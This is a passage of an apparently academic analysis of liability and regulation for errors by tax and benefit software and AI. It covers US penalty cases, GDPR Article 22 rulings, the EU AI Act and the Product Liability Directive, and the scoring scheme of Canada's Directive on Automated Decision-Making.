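The court went further in *Dealers Auto Auction of Southwest LLC v. Commissioner* in April 2025. The company ran car auctions in Phoenix and had to file a form with the IRS whenever a customer paid more than $10,000 in cash. After failing to file the forms in 2014, it bought a program called AuctionMaster to help prepare them. The program generated 116 forms for 2016, but the IRS found that the company should have filed another 266 and proposed $118,140 in penalties.

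In *Dealers Auto Auction of Southwest LLC v. Commissioner*, as reported by Current Federal Tax Developments, the penalties were for missing forms, not understated tax. They have their own reasonable-cause defense, which covers events beyond the filer's control. The court held that a software malfunction could qualify if the filer had used the software correctly, rejecting the IRS's argument that a software failure could never qualify.

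The company still lost because it could not show what had gone wrong, or even whether the program was supposed to file the forms or only print them. It had no evidence of how it installed the software or trained its staff. It had also recorded at least 212 of these forms in 2014, so a total of 116 should have made someone suspicious. According to Ling's *LLC lacks reasonable cause for information reporting failures*, the company said it believed the software was working because it was "generating some information returns."

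Hamilton, an accountant, objects that the company had tried to comply and still received the same penalties as a business that didn't care. He has a point about the size of the penalties, which doesn't depend on effort. But the court's standard was reasonable, because the company didn't need access to the code to notice that the number of forms had almost halved.

Filing late is harder to excuse. In *United States v. Boyle* (1985), the Supreme Court held that a taxpayer cannot blame an agent for missing the deadline, because anyone can find out the date and mail a return. The National Taxpayer Advocate's *2025 Purple Book* (2024), a set of proposals from the official who represents taxpayers within the IRS, argues that this makes little sense now that most people file electronically through a preparer or a software company. Someone who clicks "submit" has done about as much as she can. In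 *Dealers Auto*, the IRS cited *Boyle*, but the court distinguished it because the company had not handed over the duty to file. The company claimed instead that the software had not alerted it that a form was due.

### Chatbots, preparers and guarantees

Official advice on chatbots is brief. In *Is AI Generated Tax Advice Making the Grade?* (2024, updated January 2026), the Taxpayer Advocate Service advises people not to rely solely on AI-generated tax advice and reminds them that they are ultimately responsible for their returns. It cites a Washington Post test in which chatbots from two leading tax software companies gave wrong or irrelevant answers to as many as half of 16 complex questions. That result is now old, but the advice has not changed. The law firm Wood LLP thinks AI advice is unlikely to excuse a taxpayer who has not had a professional check it.

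The Tax Court does not appear to have decided whether a wrong answer from a chatbot can be reasonable cause. Its best-known AI case of 2026, *Clinco v. Commissioner*, concerned a restaurant owner's brief citing court decisions that did not exist. *Legal Hallucinations and Evidentiary Failures*, from Current Federal Tax Developments, reports that Judge Mark Holmes called this "a recipe for sanctions." Citing nonexistent decisions in court is different from trusting a plausible answer about a deduction, so *Clinco* offers only limited guidance on penalties for a wrong return.

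Paid professionals have clearer duties. In June 2026, the IRS office that disciplines tax practitioners issued guidance stating that "final decisions must always rest with qualified professionals," according to WICPA's *IRS outlines AI risks, Circular 230 duties for tax practitioners* (2026). The guidance applies the existing rules in Circular 230, which require practitioners to take reasonable care when they engage, supervise, train and evaluate anyone whose work they rely on. Accounting Today's *AI, due diligence and the new IRS* proposes applying the same test to software. It adds that preparers can be penalized personally for basing a position on an invented legal authority, and that putting a client's data into a public chatbot may break confidentiality rules that carry criminal penalties.

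Circular 230, however, largely does not cover people without professional credentials who only prepare returns. It governs practice before the IRS, which the IRS Office of Professional Responsibility's *Drawing the Line* (2026) distinguishes from preparing returns. The statutory penalties for paid preparers still apply to these preparers.

Software companies accept some responsibility by contract. Intuit, which makes TurboTax, has long promised to pay the penalty and interest if a calculation error in its program causes them. Such guarantees normally exclude the tax itself, which the customer owed all along, and anything caused by a wrong entry. So they would not help the divorced parent if she misunderstood a question and chose the wrong filing status. The companies have been more cautious about their chatbots. According to the Taxpayer Advocate Service, the two chatbots in the Washington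 Post test carried notices that they were still learning and that users should verify their answers.

### Whether the user should be responsible

Alarie, McCreight and Tucciarone (2023) argue that responsibility for AI tax advice should mostly stay with the professional who uses it, because she can check the advice before a client acts on it and she profits from the work. They work for Blue J Legal, which sells AI tools to tax professionals, so this arrangement suits their employer. It is still sensible for professionals, because a firm that could blame its software for mistakes would have less reason to check the output.

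A similar argument supports holding ordinary taxpayers responsible. The taxpayer, unlike the developer, knows where her child lived and what she earned. If blaming the software were a complete defense, careless taxpayers would use it as well as careful ones, and the IRS could rarely disprove it.

The objection is that users cannot inspect the tools they rely on. Alarie and colleagues acknowledge that even an expert may be unable to follow an AI system's reasoning. They suggest that if a tool becomes widely trusted, courts might consider it reasonable for taxpayers to rely on it and spare them the penalties. That goes a little too far, because popularity is poor evidence of accuracy, and TurboTax was popular when its users were losing these cases.

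A fairer test for the penalty would be whether a careful person in the taxpayer's position could have noticed the error, because the penalty punishes carelessness. She should pay the correct tax in any case, since a software error is no reason for her to owe less than her neighbor. She should notice if the return omits one of her two jobs, but she has no practical way of discovering that the code for one deduction uses adjusted gross income where the law uses modified adjusted gross income. *Dealers Auto* is roughly consistent with this test, since the court faulted the company for overlooking an obvious drop in its own numbers.

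But *Dealers Auto* also left the company to prove that the software had malfunctioned, and the developer is likely to hold most of the evidence. The difficulty of proving a malfunction depends on the system's design. With a rule-based program, an expert can enter the same facts in the same version, get the same wrong figure and point to the line of the instructions that the figure contradicts. *Morales* seemed to invite this kind of evidence, which is available whether a person or a language model wrote the code. If a language model calculated the tax directly, running it again may produce a different answer, and its developer may have withdrawn the model by the time the IRS audits the return. The taxpayer would need to have saved the conversation. Even then, she might struggle to call the answer a malfunction, because language models sometimes give wrong answers even when they are working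 normally.

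## European law on decisions made by machines alone

European law limits when an agency or company may let software make a decision about someone, while American courts look afterward at whether a taxpayer was careless to trust her software. The main European rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which has applied since May 2018. It covers any computer system that uses personal data to make decisions about people, from a rule-based calculator to a language model.

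### The bar in Article 22 and its exceptions

Under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, people have the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. A tax bill or a refused benefit has legal effects. Although Article 22 is worded as a right, the Court of Justice of the European Union held in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) that it is a prohibition in principle, so an organization can break it even if nobody objects.

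There are three exceptions. An organization may fully automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if she has explicitly consented, or if an EU or national law authorizes it and provides suitable safeguards. A tax or benefits agency will usually need such a law because it has no contract with the people it assesses, and people who depend on the agency for money are rarely free to refuse consent. Decisions that use health records or other sensitive data, such as decisions about disability benefits, must meet a stricter test.

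Whichever exception applies, the person must at least be able to obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. This review comes after a lawful automated decision. If a person is involved before the decision is made, the decision may fall outside Article 22, but only if the involvement is genuine. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, quotes European regulators' guidance that it must not be "a token review." The officer who applied the averaged income in Deanna Amato's Robodebt case would probably have failed this test, because the instructions dictated the result once Amato could not be reached.

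Prisons are a separate matter. When European authorities carry out criminal penalties, another EU directive applies, with a similar bar on solely automated decisions.

### When a score counts as the decision

SCHUFA is a private German company that estimates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the judgment calls OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to erase some of it. SCHUFA told her her score and described its methods in broad terms, but refused to disclose the factors and their weights because they were trade secrets. It also argued that the lender, not SCHUFA, had made the decision.

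If SCHUFA was right, OQ could not get an explanation from anyone, because SCHUFA would have no duty to give one and the lender generally would not know how the score worked. The Court of Justice of the European Union closed this gap by reading "decision" broadly. It held that calculating a score is itself a decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

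SCHUFA's own scoring therefore had to fall under one of the three exceptions, even though a bank sent the rejection letter. The German court doubted that national law provided one, because the relevant statute regulated how companies used scores, not how SCHUFA produced them.

The same reasoning could apply to a legal calculation. If caseworkers adopt a program's benefit figure in almost every case, the figure may count as the decision, even if caseworkers sign it. But this does not make every software developer responsible. SCHUFA chose its own data and methods, which made it a "controller" under the GDPR. If a contractor only processes data on an agency's instructions, as FAST said it had done in Michigan, the agency would usually keep the main duties.

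It is often hard to tell how heavily a company relied on a score, especially for the person it rejected. Germany's Federal Court of Justice faced this problem in four cases brought by people who wanted more information from SCHUFA. On 21 October 2026, it set aside the earlier judgments and sent the cases back to Dresden, according to ntv's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026). The right to details depends on whether the company relied heavily on the score when deciding about the contract (Nicolas, *SCHUFA-Urteil*, 2026).

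Hesse (2026) reports in *SCHUFA vor Gericht* that SCHUFA does not have to disclose more for now, but that the court strengthened people's position on proof. In *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, Hubrig (2026) nevertheless thinks the rulings set a dangerous course and that people overlooked them because SCHUFA was already replacing its old scoring model. Her concern is reasonable, since a person may want to check a score before a lender or landlord turns her down because of it, and a right that depends on a company's use of the score is little help to her then.

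### What explanation a person can demand

Someone subject to a solely automated decision can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved." The leading case on what this means began when an Austrian phone company refused a woman known as CK a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet later gave her information suggesting that her credit was very good. It also said it had weighted certain data about her equally, which did not explain why the phone company had turned her down.

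An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought CK needed her data, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert would also have required a list of scores that the company had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could verify the answer.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to reach an automated decision, briefly and in a form the person can understand. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is enough. The court suggested that it could be enough to tell CK, the person in the case, how far different data would have changed her result.

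This kind of explanation works well when a legal calculation relies on a mistaken fact. An agency could tell the divorced American parent that her tax would have been $1,072 lower if her child had lived with her for seven months instead of five. She would then know what to dispute. But she or an adviser would need the full calculation to find a mistake in the code, such as a deduction that uses the wrong definition of income. The judgment does not prevent an agency from providing both, and an agency would have little basis for calling the tax code a trade secret.

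A company that claims a trade secret must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. The judges also rejected an Austrian law that generally denied access when disclosure would compromise a business secret.

CK had won a ruling in October 2019 that the company owed her either a meaningful explanation or adequate reasons for withholding one. More than five years later, she was still trying to enforce that ruling. Few people would fight that long over €10 a month, so the right to an explanation will probably work only if regulators enforce it.

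### The Uber fine and its limits for public agencies

In 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for making solely automated decisions about drivers, in breach of Article 22, and for failing to inform them properly. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a summary published in October, says that Uber's system temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts for suspected fraud or low customer ratings. If the ratings stayed low, the deactivation became permanent. Drivers lost their income from Uber while they were locked out.

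The case began with complaints by 171 French drivers and concerned incidents between 2018 and 2022. When the fine became public in August, *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers' rights* (Gore-Langton, 2026) described it as the second-largest ever under European privacy law. Uber has stopped the practices and appealed, and no court has given a final decision.

As in Michigan, software cut off someone's income on suspicion of fraud alone. However, a public agency might not face a fine like this, because the GDPR lets each country decide whether regulators can fine public bodies, and Germany generally exempts its own. People harmed by an agency there have to rely more on appeals, orders from the regulator and claims for compensation.

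### German tax assessments without an official

Germany has automated income tax assessment under the exception for decisions authorized by law. Since 2017, its General Tax Code has allowed tax offices to issue and correct assessments entirely by computer, unless there is a reason for an official to handle the case. Taxpayers can give the office such a reason by writing an explanation in a designated free-text field on the return. MiDAS, by contrast, ignored written explanations from people who had not chosen "Other."

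Tax offices also use a risk-management program to choose returns for officials to examine. By law, the program must select some returns at random, and officials must be able to choose others themselves. The random cases can reveal errors that the program does not flag as risky. The tax authorities can keep the details of the program secret so that people cannot learn how to avoid selection.

Germany's general law on administrative decisions allows an agency to fully automate a decision only if a specific law permits it and the agency has neither discretion nor a margin of judgment. The general law does not govern taxes, but income tax would meet the second condition because an official cannot choose how much someone owes.

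A decision can still be hard to automate when the law leaves officials no discretion. The American head-of-household rule gives them no choice either, yet it depends on facts that no database holds. The German test covers only whether the law leaves officials a choice, not how difficult the facts are, so the free-text field and the right to object are still necessary.

### One erroneous tax notice in eleven legal systems

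*An Erroneous Determination by an AI-Driven Fiscal Program* (Zußner and Wang, 2026) contributes to a comparison of how eleven legal systems would handle a tax notice that nobody can explain. A fictional taxpayer, Mrs Lupin, receives a demand for extra tax and a penalty for 2022, although she says her income was the same as in 2021. The demand comes from a data-mining system trained on past records to detect fraud, unlike an ordinary assessment, which a rule-based program calculates.

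Most contributors expect her to succeed, largely because the authority cannot give reasons for the demand. Administrative law has long required authorities to give reasons, and in many countries this would help her even without special rules on AI. The French contributor thinks she would win without seeing the source code, which the law would keep secret to protect fraud investigations.

The remedies differ more than the outcomes. The German tax court would investigate the taxpayer's finances, cancel the incorrect notice and set the correct tax itself, since the authority has no discretion over the amount. Austria's court would also decide the case itself and could not accept the algorithm's result without examining it. French judges can cancel or reduce the tax. In the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, the contributors expect the court to annul the decision and require the authority to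 decide again.

The German approach seems best for a legal calculation, because there is a correct figure and an authority that could not explain its first answer may not do much better on its second. Sending a case back makes more sense when the law gives the authority a choice that a judge should not make for it.

The American contributors think a federal court would be unlikely to consider Mrs Lupin's tax afresh. That seems too pessimistic, because the U.S. Tax Court normally does this when a taxpayer challenges a proposed tax increase by the deadline.

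Germany would also treat the accusation of fraud separately from the tax bill, a separation that Michigan's system lacked. German prosecutors would have to prove that she had withheld tax negligently or intentionally, and a flag from the algorithm would not count as evidence.

### Britain's looser rules

Britain kept the GDPR in its own law after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced its version of Article 22. Since 5 February 2026, as Rijo explains, organizations may generally automate significant decisions if they provide safeguards. They must tell people about these decisions and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data.

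Under the EU rule, an agency must find an exception before it automates a decision. A British agency can often go ahead and deal with objections afterward, although it still needs a lawful basis for using the data and must stay within its statutory powers. The British approach therefore relies more on the affected person to notice a mistake and ask for help. Robodebt and MiDAS both harmed people who never saw the letters inviting them to respond, so the British safeguards will be weak if agencies treat sending a notice as enough.

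For fixed calculations, the change may not matter much. *Artificial intelligence in automated decision-making in tax administration* (Nathwani, 2024) distinguishes mechanical decisions by Britain's tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), from those that require discretion. Many penalties for late tax returns are mechanical. Someone who owes £2,000 and files just over six months late can incur an initial £100, then £900 in daily penalties, then the greater of £300 and 5% of the tax. Any correctly written program should calculate the same total, £1,300.

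Other penalties require more judgment. If someone failed to tell HMRC that she owed tax but later came forward, HMRC must reduce her penalty to reflect "the quality of the disclosure." Two officials could reasonably disagree about that quality. The British data protection rules do not contain Germany's general ban on fully automating discretionary decisions, so any limit must come from other areas of public law.

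Nathwani also points out that when an official reviews the output of an opaque AI system, the reasons she gives may only be her theory of why it reached that result. He wants Parliament to give taxpayers enforceable rights, including notice that HMRC used AI and an explanation of the outcome. He would also require testing before use, a period of parallel testing afterward, and annual audits. These proposals seem more useful than a right to human review alone, because they could uncover errors that no taxpayer has reported.

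### Which legal calculations are high-risk under the AI Act

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems themselves. Most of its duties concern high-risk systems, and whether a system is high-risk depends on its intended use. The table shows how the Act's main categories apply to legal work.

| Use of an AI system | Position under the Act |
|---|---|
| Assessing eligibility for essential public benefits, or granting, reducing, revoking or reclaiming them | High-risk |
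| Helping a court research facts and law or apply the law to a case | High-risk |
| Scoring a person's creditworthiness | High-risk |
| Calculating an ordinary tax assessment for a tax office | Not listed |
| Anonymizing judgments or doing similar court administration | Not high-risk |

A listed system can be exempt from the classification if it poses no significant risk and only does a narrow procedural task, a preparatory task or something similar. A tool that only sorts incoming documents might qualify. Systems that profile people cannot use this exemption.

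The Act lists high-risk uses one by one and leaves out tax assessment, which produces a strange result. An AI system that wrongly reclaims €1,000 in benefits is high-risk, but one that wrongly adds €1,000 to a tax bill probably is not. In the comparative study, Leonardo Parona reaches the same conclusion about Mrs Lupin's fraud detector, but he relies on the Act's exception for detecting financial fraud, which belongs to the entry on credit scoring. The better reason is that tax assessment is not on the list.

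The Act's definition of AI is a more important limit. It covers only systems that infer how to produce their output, and the preamble excludes systems that only execute rules defined solely by people. Robodebt, MiDAS and the Calculate Release Dates service would therefore probably fall outside it. The GDPR's rules on automated decisions do not depend on this distinction.

Conventional software is easier to inspect than AI, which is a good reason to regulate it more lightly, but being easier to inspect did not prevent Robodebt. An agency that replaced its rule-based benefits calculator with a language model would take on many new duties, even if it had supervised the calculator badly.

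The boundary may also be difficult to apply to tax programs like those in *Law and Order*, where a language model writes code and an ordinary computer runs it. The exclusion does not neatly fit because people did not define all of the rules, but the finished program makes no new inferences when it calculates someone's tax. Regulating the program according to how well people have tested its code would be more sensible than regulating it according to who or what wrote it.

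### Human oversight and the division of duties

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its capabilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, and stay aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output and stop the system safely.

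Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, a caseworker checking a benefits calculation should see the income records and the period they cover, and be able to change the result easily. The article does not require someone to recalculate every award. Oversight measures have to suit the risks, the context and the system's level of autonomy. Canada's directive is more specific about which decisions need which safeguards.

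The Act gives most of the design work to the "provider," which roughly means the developer. The provider must manage risks, use suitable data, keep technical documentation, build in logging, achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and give the deployer clear instructions.

The deployer must follow those instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must monitor the system, keep logs under its control for at least six months, and make sure any input data it controls are relevant. Public bodies generally have to assess a listed system's effects on fundamental rights before they first use it. They must also tell people when the system makes or helps make decisions about them.

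Suppose an AI system underestimates benefits for people with irregular wages. If the provider tested it only on people with steady jobs, the provider has probably failed in its duties. If the agency entered annual averages when the instructions specified fortnightly income, the agency is at fault. An agency that builds its own system has both sets of duties, and a deployer can become a provider by substantially modifying a high-risk system.

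The Act also gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer relies on a listed system's output for a decision that significantly harms them. The right can apply even when a person makes the final decision, so it covers cases that Article 22 does not.

The main high-risk duties were due to apply on 2 August 2026. Amendments adopted that year postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including benefits and the courts, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. Many systems in use before the new dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. For now, people challenging an automated benefit decision in the EU have to rely mainly on the GDPR and national law.

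### Product liability for a wrong figure

People can get compensation for their losses under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, though not under the AI Act itself. They do not have to prove that a manufacturer was careless. Member states must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products placed on the market or put into service after that date.

The directive explicitly treats software as a product, including software that people use online, so developers can be liable as manufacturers. The directive does not cover free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. It also does not treat information as a product, so a wrong tax rate in an e-book would fall outside it. A calculator that applied the wrong rate would at least be a product.

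The directive covers death, personal injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data, with exclusions for property and data used only for professional purposes. It does not cover pure financial loss, so someone who overpays €1,000 because of tax software cannot use the directive to get the money back.

The result can change if the mistake makes someone ill. Suppose faulty software stops a woman's €900 monthly benefit for six months, and she develops a medically recognized depressive illness as a result. She pays €1,200 for treatment and loses €3,000 in wages while unable to work. She could potentially recover this €4,200 because it follows from her illness. The €5,400 in missing benefits did not result from the illness, so she would have to recover it another way.

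She would still need to show that the software was defective, which generally means that it lacked the safety people were entitled to expect. A developer might argue that the accuracy of a benefit figure has nothing to do with safety, or that the agency's decision, not the program, caused her illness. The directive lets courts order disclosure of evidence and, in some technically complex cases, presume a defect or a causal link. But these presumptions do not make a financial loss count as an injury.

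This leaves most victims of wrong calculations outside the directive. Someone who paid an unlawful debt like those in Robodebt could not use it just to recover the money, and a prisoner held for an extra week because of a software error could not claim for the lost liberty alone. The directive would be more useful to people whose false debts caused psychiatric illness. Even they might have difficulty claiming if a public agency had built the software for itself, because the directive covers products supplied or used in the course of a commercial activity.

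This limit is defensible because a small error in a popular tax program could otherwise make its developer liable for every customer's financial losses. The total could be enormous, and customers may already have claims under their contracts. But a benefit claimant has no contract with the agency's supplier and did not choose the software. Her best remedy for the missing money is usually an appeal against the agency, possibly followed by a claim against the state.

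The GDPR also allows compensation for financial and emotional harm caused by a breach, so a person might recover losses from an unlawful solely automated decision. She has to prove the breach and the harm, and an incorrect result does not automatically establish either. If an agency lawfully automated the decision and its safeguards worked properly, she might have no GDPR claim even though the figure is wrong.

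The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make some of these cases easier. It would have helped claimants get evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, let courts presume that a defendant's fault had caused the system's output. Because it built on national liability rules, it could have helped with purely financial losses where those rules already covered them. It applied only to AI, so it would not have helped people harmed by conventional rule-based software. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement.

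## Canada's directive: matching supervision to the stakes

In Canada, federal departments fill in a scored questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, and the score determines how much supervision a system needs. Under the EU's AI Act, a list of high-risk uses determines which systems need close supervision. The Canadian questionnaire is part of the Treasury Board's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in 2019. The Treasury Board is the cabinet committee that sets management rules for federal departments. The directive was last amended on 24 June 2025, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. Departments had until 24 June 2026 to make existing systems comply, according to *SCITUS* (2026).

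### Which systems the directive covers

The directive applies to systems that make, or help officials make, decisions affecting people's legal rights, privileges or interests. Under the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, these systems include rule-based programs as well as machine learning, so the directive covers software that the AI Act would probably leave out. It also covers systems that only give an officer a score or a summary, so a department can't avoid the rules by having someone sign each decision.

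The directive has a large exception for legal calculations. It covers a system only if the system assists or replaces human judgment, so the guide excludes software that automates calculations or applies straightforward criteria from a statute, such as a minimum age of 18. A program that applies tax brackets to taxable income would be exempt, and one like England's Calculate Release Dates service probably would be too.

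This is reasonable if the code follows the law, but the department could be wrong about that. Robodebt's income averaging looked like a plain calculation. Under the Canadian guide, it should count as judgment because officials devised the rule themselves. But officials who wrongly believed they were only applying the statute might never fill in the questionnaire. Departments could reduce this risk by publishing a short explanation for each exemption.

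The directive binds about 97 federal institutions. It does not cover the Canada Revenue Agency, which collects federal taxes, because of the agency's founding law. It also does not cover the Canadian Armed Forces or national security systems, although the government encourages departments to apply as much of the directive as they can to those systems.

The directive exempts systems that a department built or bought before April 2020 until the department significantly modifies them. Canada's immigration department has used one such system, Chinook, since 2018. It is a tool based on Microsoft Excel that condenses visa applications into short summaries. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reports that immigration lawyers complained that officers relied on the summaries and gave generic reasons for refusals. The directive would cover a new tool that summarized applications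 in this way, but it would exempt Chinook unless the department has significantly modified it.

### From a score to a level

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, as updated in May 2026, has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points. The points scored on these questions add up to the raw impact score. Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover what the department has done to reduce the risks, such as consulting people, keeping an audit trail or protecting privacy.

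The mitigation score has no effect unless it reaches 80% of the maximum, or 62 points. If it does, the department deducts 15% from the raw score. The resulting score, as a percentage of 169, determines the level.

The table lists the main requirements at each level. They come from the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), the consultation draft for the 2025 amendments, so the adopted wording may differ in places.

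| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0–25% | 26–50% | 51–75% | 76–100% |
| Likely impact | Little or none | Moderate | High | Very high |
| Final decision | Software may decide | Software may decide | Human | Human |
| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Notice | Plain-language notice | Plain-language notice | Notice with a link to the explanation | Notice with a link to the explanation |
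| Explanation | General, published | General, plus individual reasons for a refusal | General, plus individual reasons for a refusal | General, plus individual reasons for a refusal |
| Approval | Assistant deputy minister | Assistant deputy minister | Deputy head | Treasury Board |

At Levels I and II, staff still carry out quality assurance and can override the software. At Levels III and IV, they must also review its output for accuracy and appropriateness before a person makes the final decision. The reasons given in each case must state the main factors behind the output and how officials used it.

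At every level, departments must tell people how to challenge a decision, and under the draft, the process should also be timely, effective and easy to use. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that departments must also test the data and the underlying model for accuracy and bias at every level before launch.

A department fills in the questionnaire when it starts designing a system and again before launch, then publishes the final result. It must update the assessment on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change.

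### The same software with different stakes

Suppose a department's software estimates a claimant's weekly earnings when her employer's records are incomplete. The directive applies because someone had to use judgment to decide how to fill the gaps. In one version, the software adjusts her next payment by up to $40, and the department can correct a mistake the following week. In the other, the software stops her benefit if the estimate is too high, and an appeal takes months. The scores below are invented, but the maximums are official.

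| Risk area | Maximum | Adjusts a payment | Stops the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 22 | 8 | 8 |
| System | 17 | 6 | 6 |
| Algorithm | 15 | 6 | 6 |
| Decision | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Impact | 52 | 10 | 42 |
| Data | 55 | 26 | 26 |
| Raw impact score | 169 | 60 | 92 |
| Percentage | 100% | 36% | 54% |
| Level | | II | III |

The only difference is in the answers about impact. Stopping the benefit does more harm to the claimant's finances and possibly her health, the harm lasts longer, and it is harder to reverse. Those answers are enough to require a human to make the final decision to stop the benefit, while the software can adjust payments on its own.

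However, the mitigation score can remove that requirement. If the department scores 62 on mitigation, the raw score of 92 falls to 78.2, which is 46%, or Level II. The directive would then allow software to stop someone's income without an official's decision, although losing the money would be just as serious for her. The same deduction would lower any raw score between 86 and 99 to Level II. A department with 61 mitigation points might gain the 62nd by improving its privacy protections, which would not correct a wrong estimate of earnings.

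The weights also limit the effect of the impact answers, which account for fewer points than the answers about data. If the other five areas had added up to 30 points instead of 50, even the maximum impact score would have brought the total to only 82 points, or 49%. It would be safer to put any system that can end a person's main income in Level III or above, whatever its score.

### Published assessments and the AI register

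Employment Insurance, Canada's federal unemployment benefit program, uses machine learning to find claims where a recalculation would not change the benefit. Officers can apparently skip those recalculations. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* rate the system at Level I, with a raw score of 30 and a mitigation score of 29.

Those scores probably come from an earlier version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, which had maximums of 126 and 46. On that scale, the raw score was 24% and the mitigation score was too low for a deduction. Three more risk points would have put the system in Level II and required a peer review. At Level I, the department did not have to arrange one or notify claimants.

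Officers recalculate a claim if the claimant asks about her file, and the French version of the assessment, the Government of Canada's *Résultats de l'évaluation de l'incidence algorithmique*, mentions random manual checks. The random checks are probably the better safeguard, because someone who missed a higher payment when the model skipped her claim would have little reason to ask, especially if nobody had told her about the model. The 2024 draft would require a notice even at Level I.

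Publishing an assessment does not necessarily help the people affected. The immigration department published one for a tool that sorts temporary visa applications by risk, along with a peer review by the National Research Council. Das and colleagues compared these documents with applicants' discussions on Reddit and found that applicants still relied on one another to work out how the department made decisions. The assessment also did not account for the harm that waiting did to them. Reddit users may not be typical applicants, so the study cannot show how common these problems are. Still, waiting is an obvious harm of a system that decides how applications are processed.

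In November 2025, the government released a register of its AI systems, compiled partly from these assessments. In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) counted 409 systems across 42 departments and agencies, 86% of them for internal use. The entries rarely explained how staff learned to interpret the output or recognize failures. The researchers warned that such registers could turn accountability into "a performative compliance exercise."

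The register cannot be used to calculate a compliance rate because many internal tools do not need an assessment, and some rule-based systems that do need one may not count as AI. A more useful figure would be the share of covered systems with a current assessment.

The government has also criticized the directive. Its *DADM 3rd Review Phase 2 Consultation Deck* identified "critical gaps" and "blind spots" that limited the directive's effectiveness. Amendments in 2023 strengthened the rules on explanations, bias testing and peer review. The 2024 draft also required departments to record complaints and human overrides and use them to correct problems, and it assigned the Treasury Board's staff to monitor how departments applied the directive.

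### Whether consequences are the right measure

Supervising high-stakes decisions more closely makes sense because careful review takes time. If officials have to approve every $40 adjustment, they will have less time to examine decisions that stop someone's benefit, and may approve both without much thought. A department can also estimate the consequences of a mistake before launch, when it has no record of how the system performs on real cases.

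But departments score their own systems, and a manager who wants to launch one has a reason to describe its effects as moderate. The draft has peer reviewers examine the assessment as well as the system, but only from Level II upward. No outside expert has to check a department's claim that its system belongs in Level I, where an underestimated system is most likely to end up. Reviewing a random sample of Level I assessments would address this with fairly little work.

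The scoring instructions make this problem worse. If a department does not know the answer to a question, it must choose the option with the lowest score. In the example, unknown answers worth eight points would reduce the score from 92 to 84 and return the system to Level II, where it would need less supervision only because the department lacked information about it. Unknown answers should get the highest score until the department finds the correct ones.

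Another objection is that the level depends mainly on what a mistake could do and what data the system uses, rather than on how often the system is wrong. Suppose a Level I program makes a million small adjustments a year and gets 3% of them wrong. Then 30,000 people would get the wrong payment, and the directive would not require a human to decide any of their cases. Departments have to monitor outcomes, but a high error rate does not automatically raise the level. To raise it, they would have to complete a new assessment, and the score might not change much.

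A better scheme would raise the level when audits found too many errors. The error rate should come from a random sample of decisions, not just from appeals. Nobody had appealed the false fraud findings in Michigan's 2017 review, so an error rate based only on appeals would have missed them.

In its submission on the directive, *AIGS weighs in on the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the advocacy group AIGS Canada called for continuous monitoring and safeguards comparable to those in nuclear power and aviation. Safeguards that strict would be excessive for small payment adjustments, but continuous monitoring would be worthwhile for any system that makes decisions in bulk.

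Enforcement is also internal, with the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat overseeing compliance. The 2023 version of its *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* allowed the Treasury Board to respond to violations with any measure available under the Financial Administration Act. The 2024 draft dropped that clause, although the government's general compliance rules presumably still apply. Neither version set fines like the one Uber received under the GDPR.

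At Levels III and IV, much depends on whether the official who makes the final decision catches mistakes. Michigan's investigators often missed them. The override records that the draft requires could help identify weak review. If an official changed none of 5,000 recommendations, the system might be extremely accurate, or she might not be checking them. The department could find out which by planting a few errors.

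## Experiments on whether human reviewers catch machine errors

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveyed 41 policy documents, including Canada's directive, and concluded that people usually can't do the checking these policies require. If so, requiring a human to make the final decision may do little for the people affected and may make a bad system look safe.

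### Green's argument and his alternative

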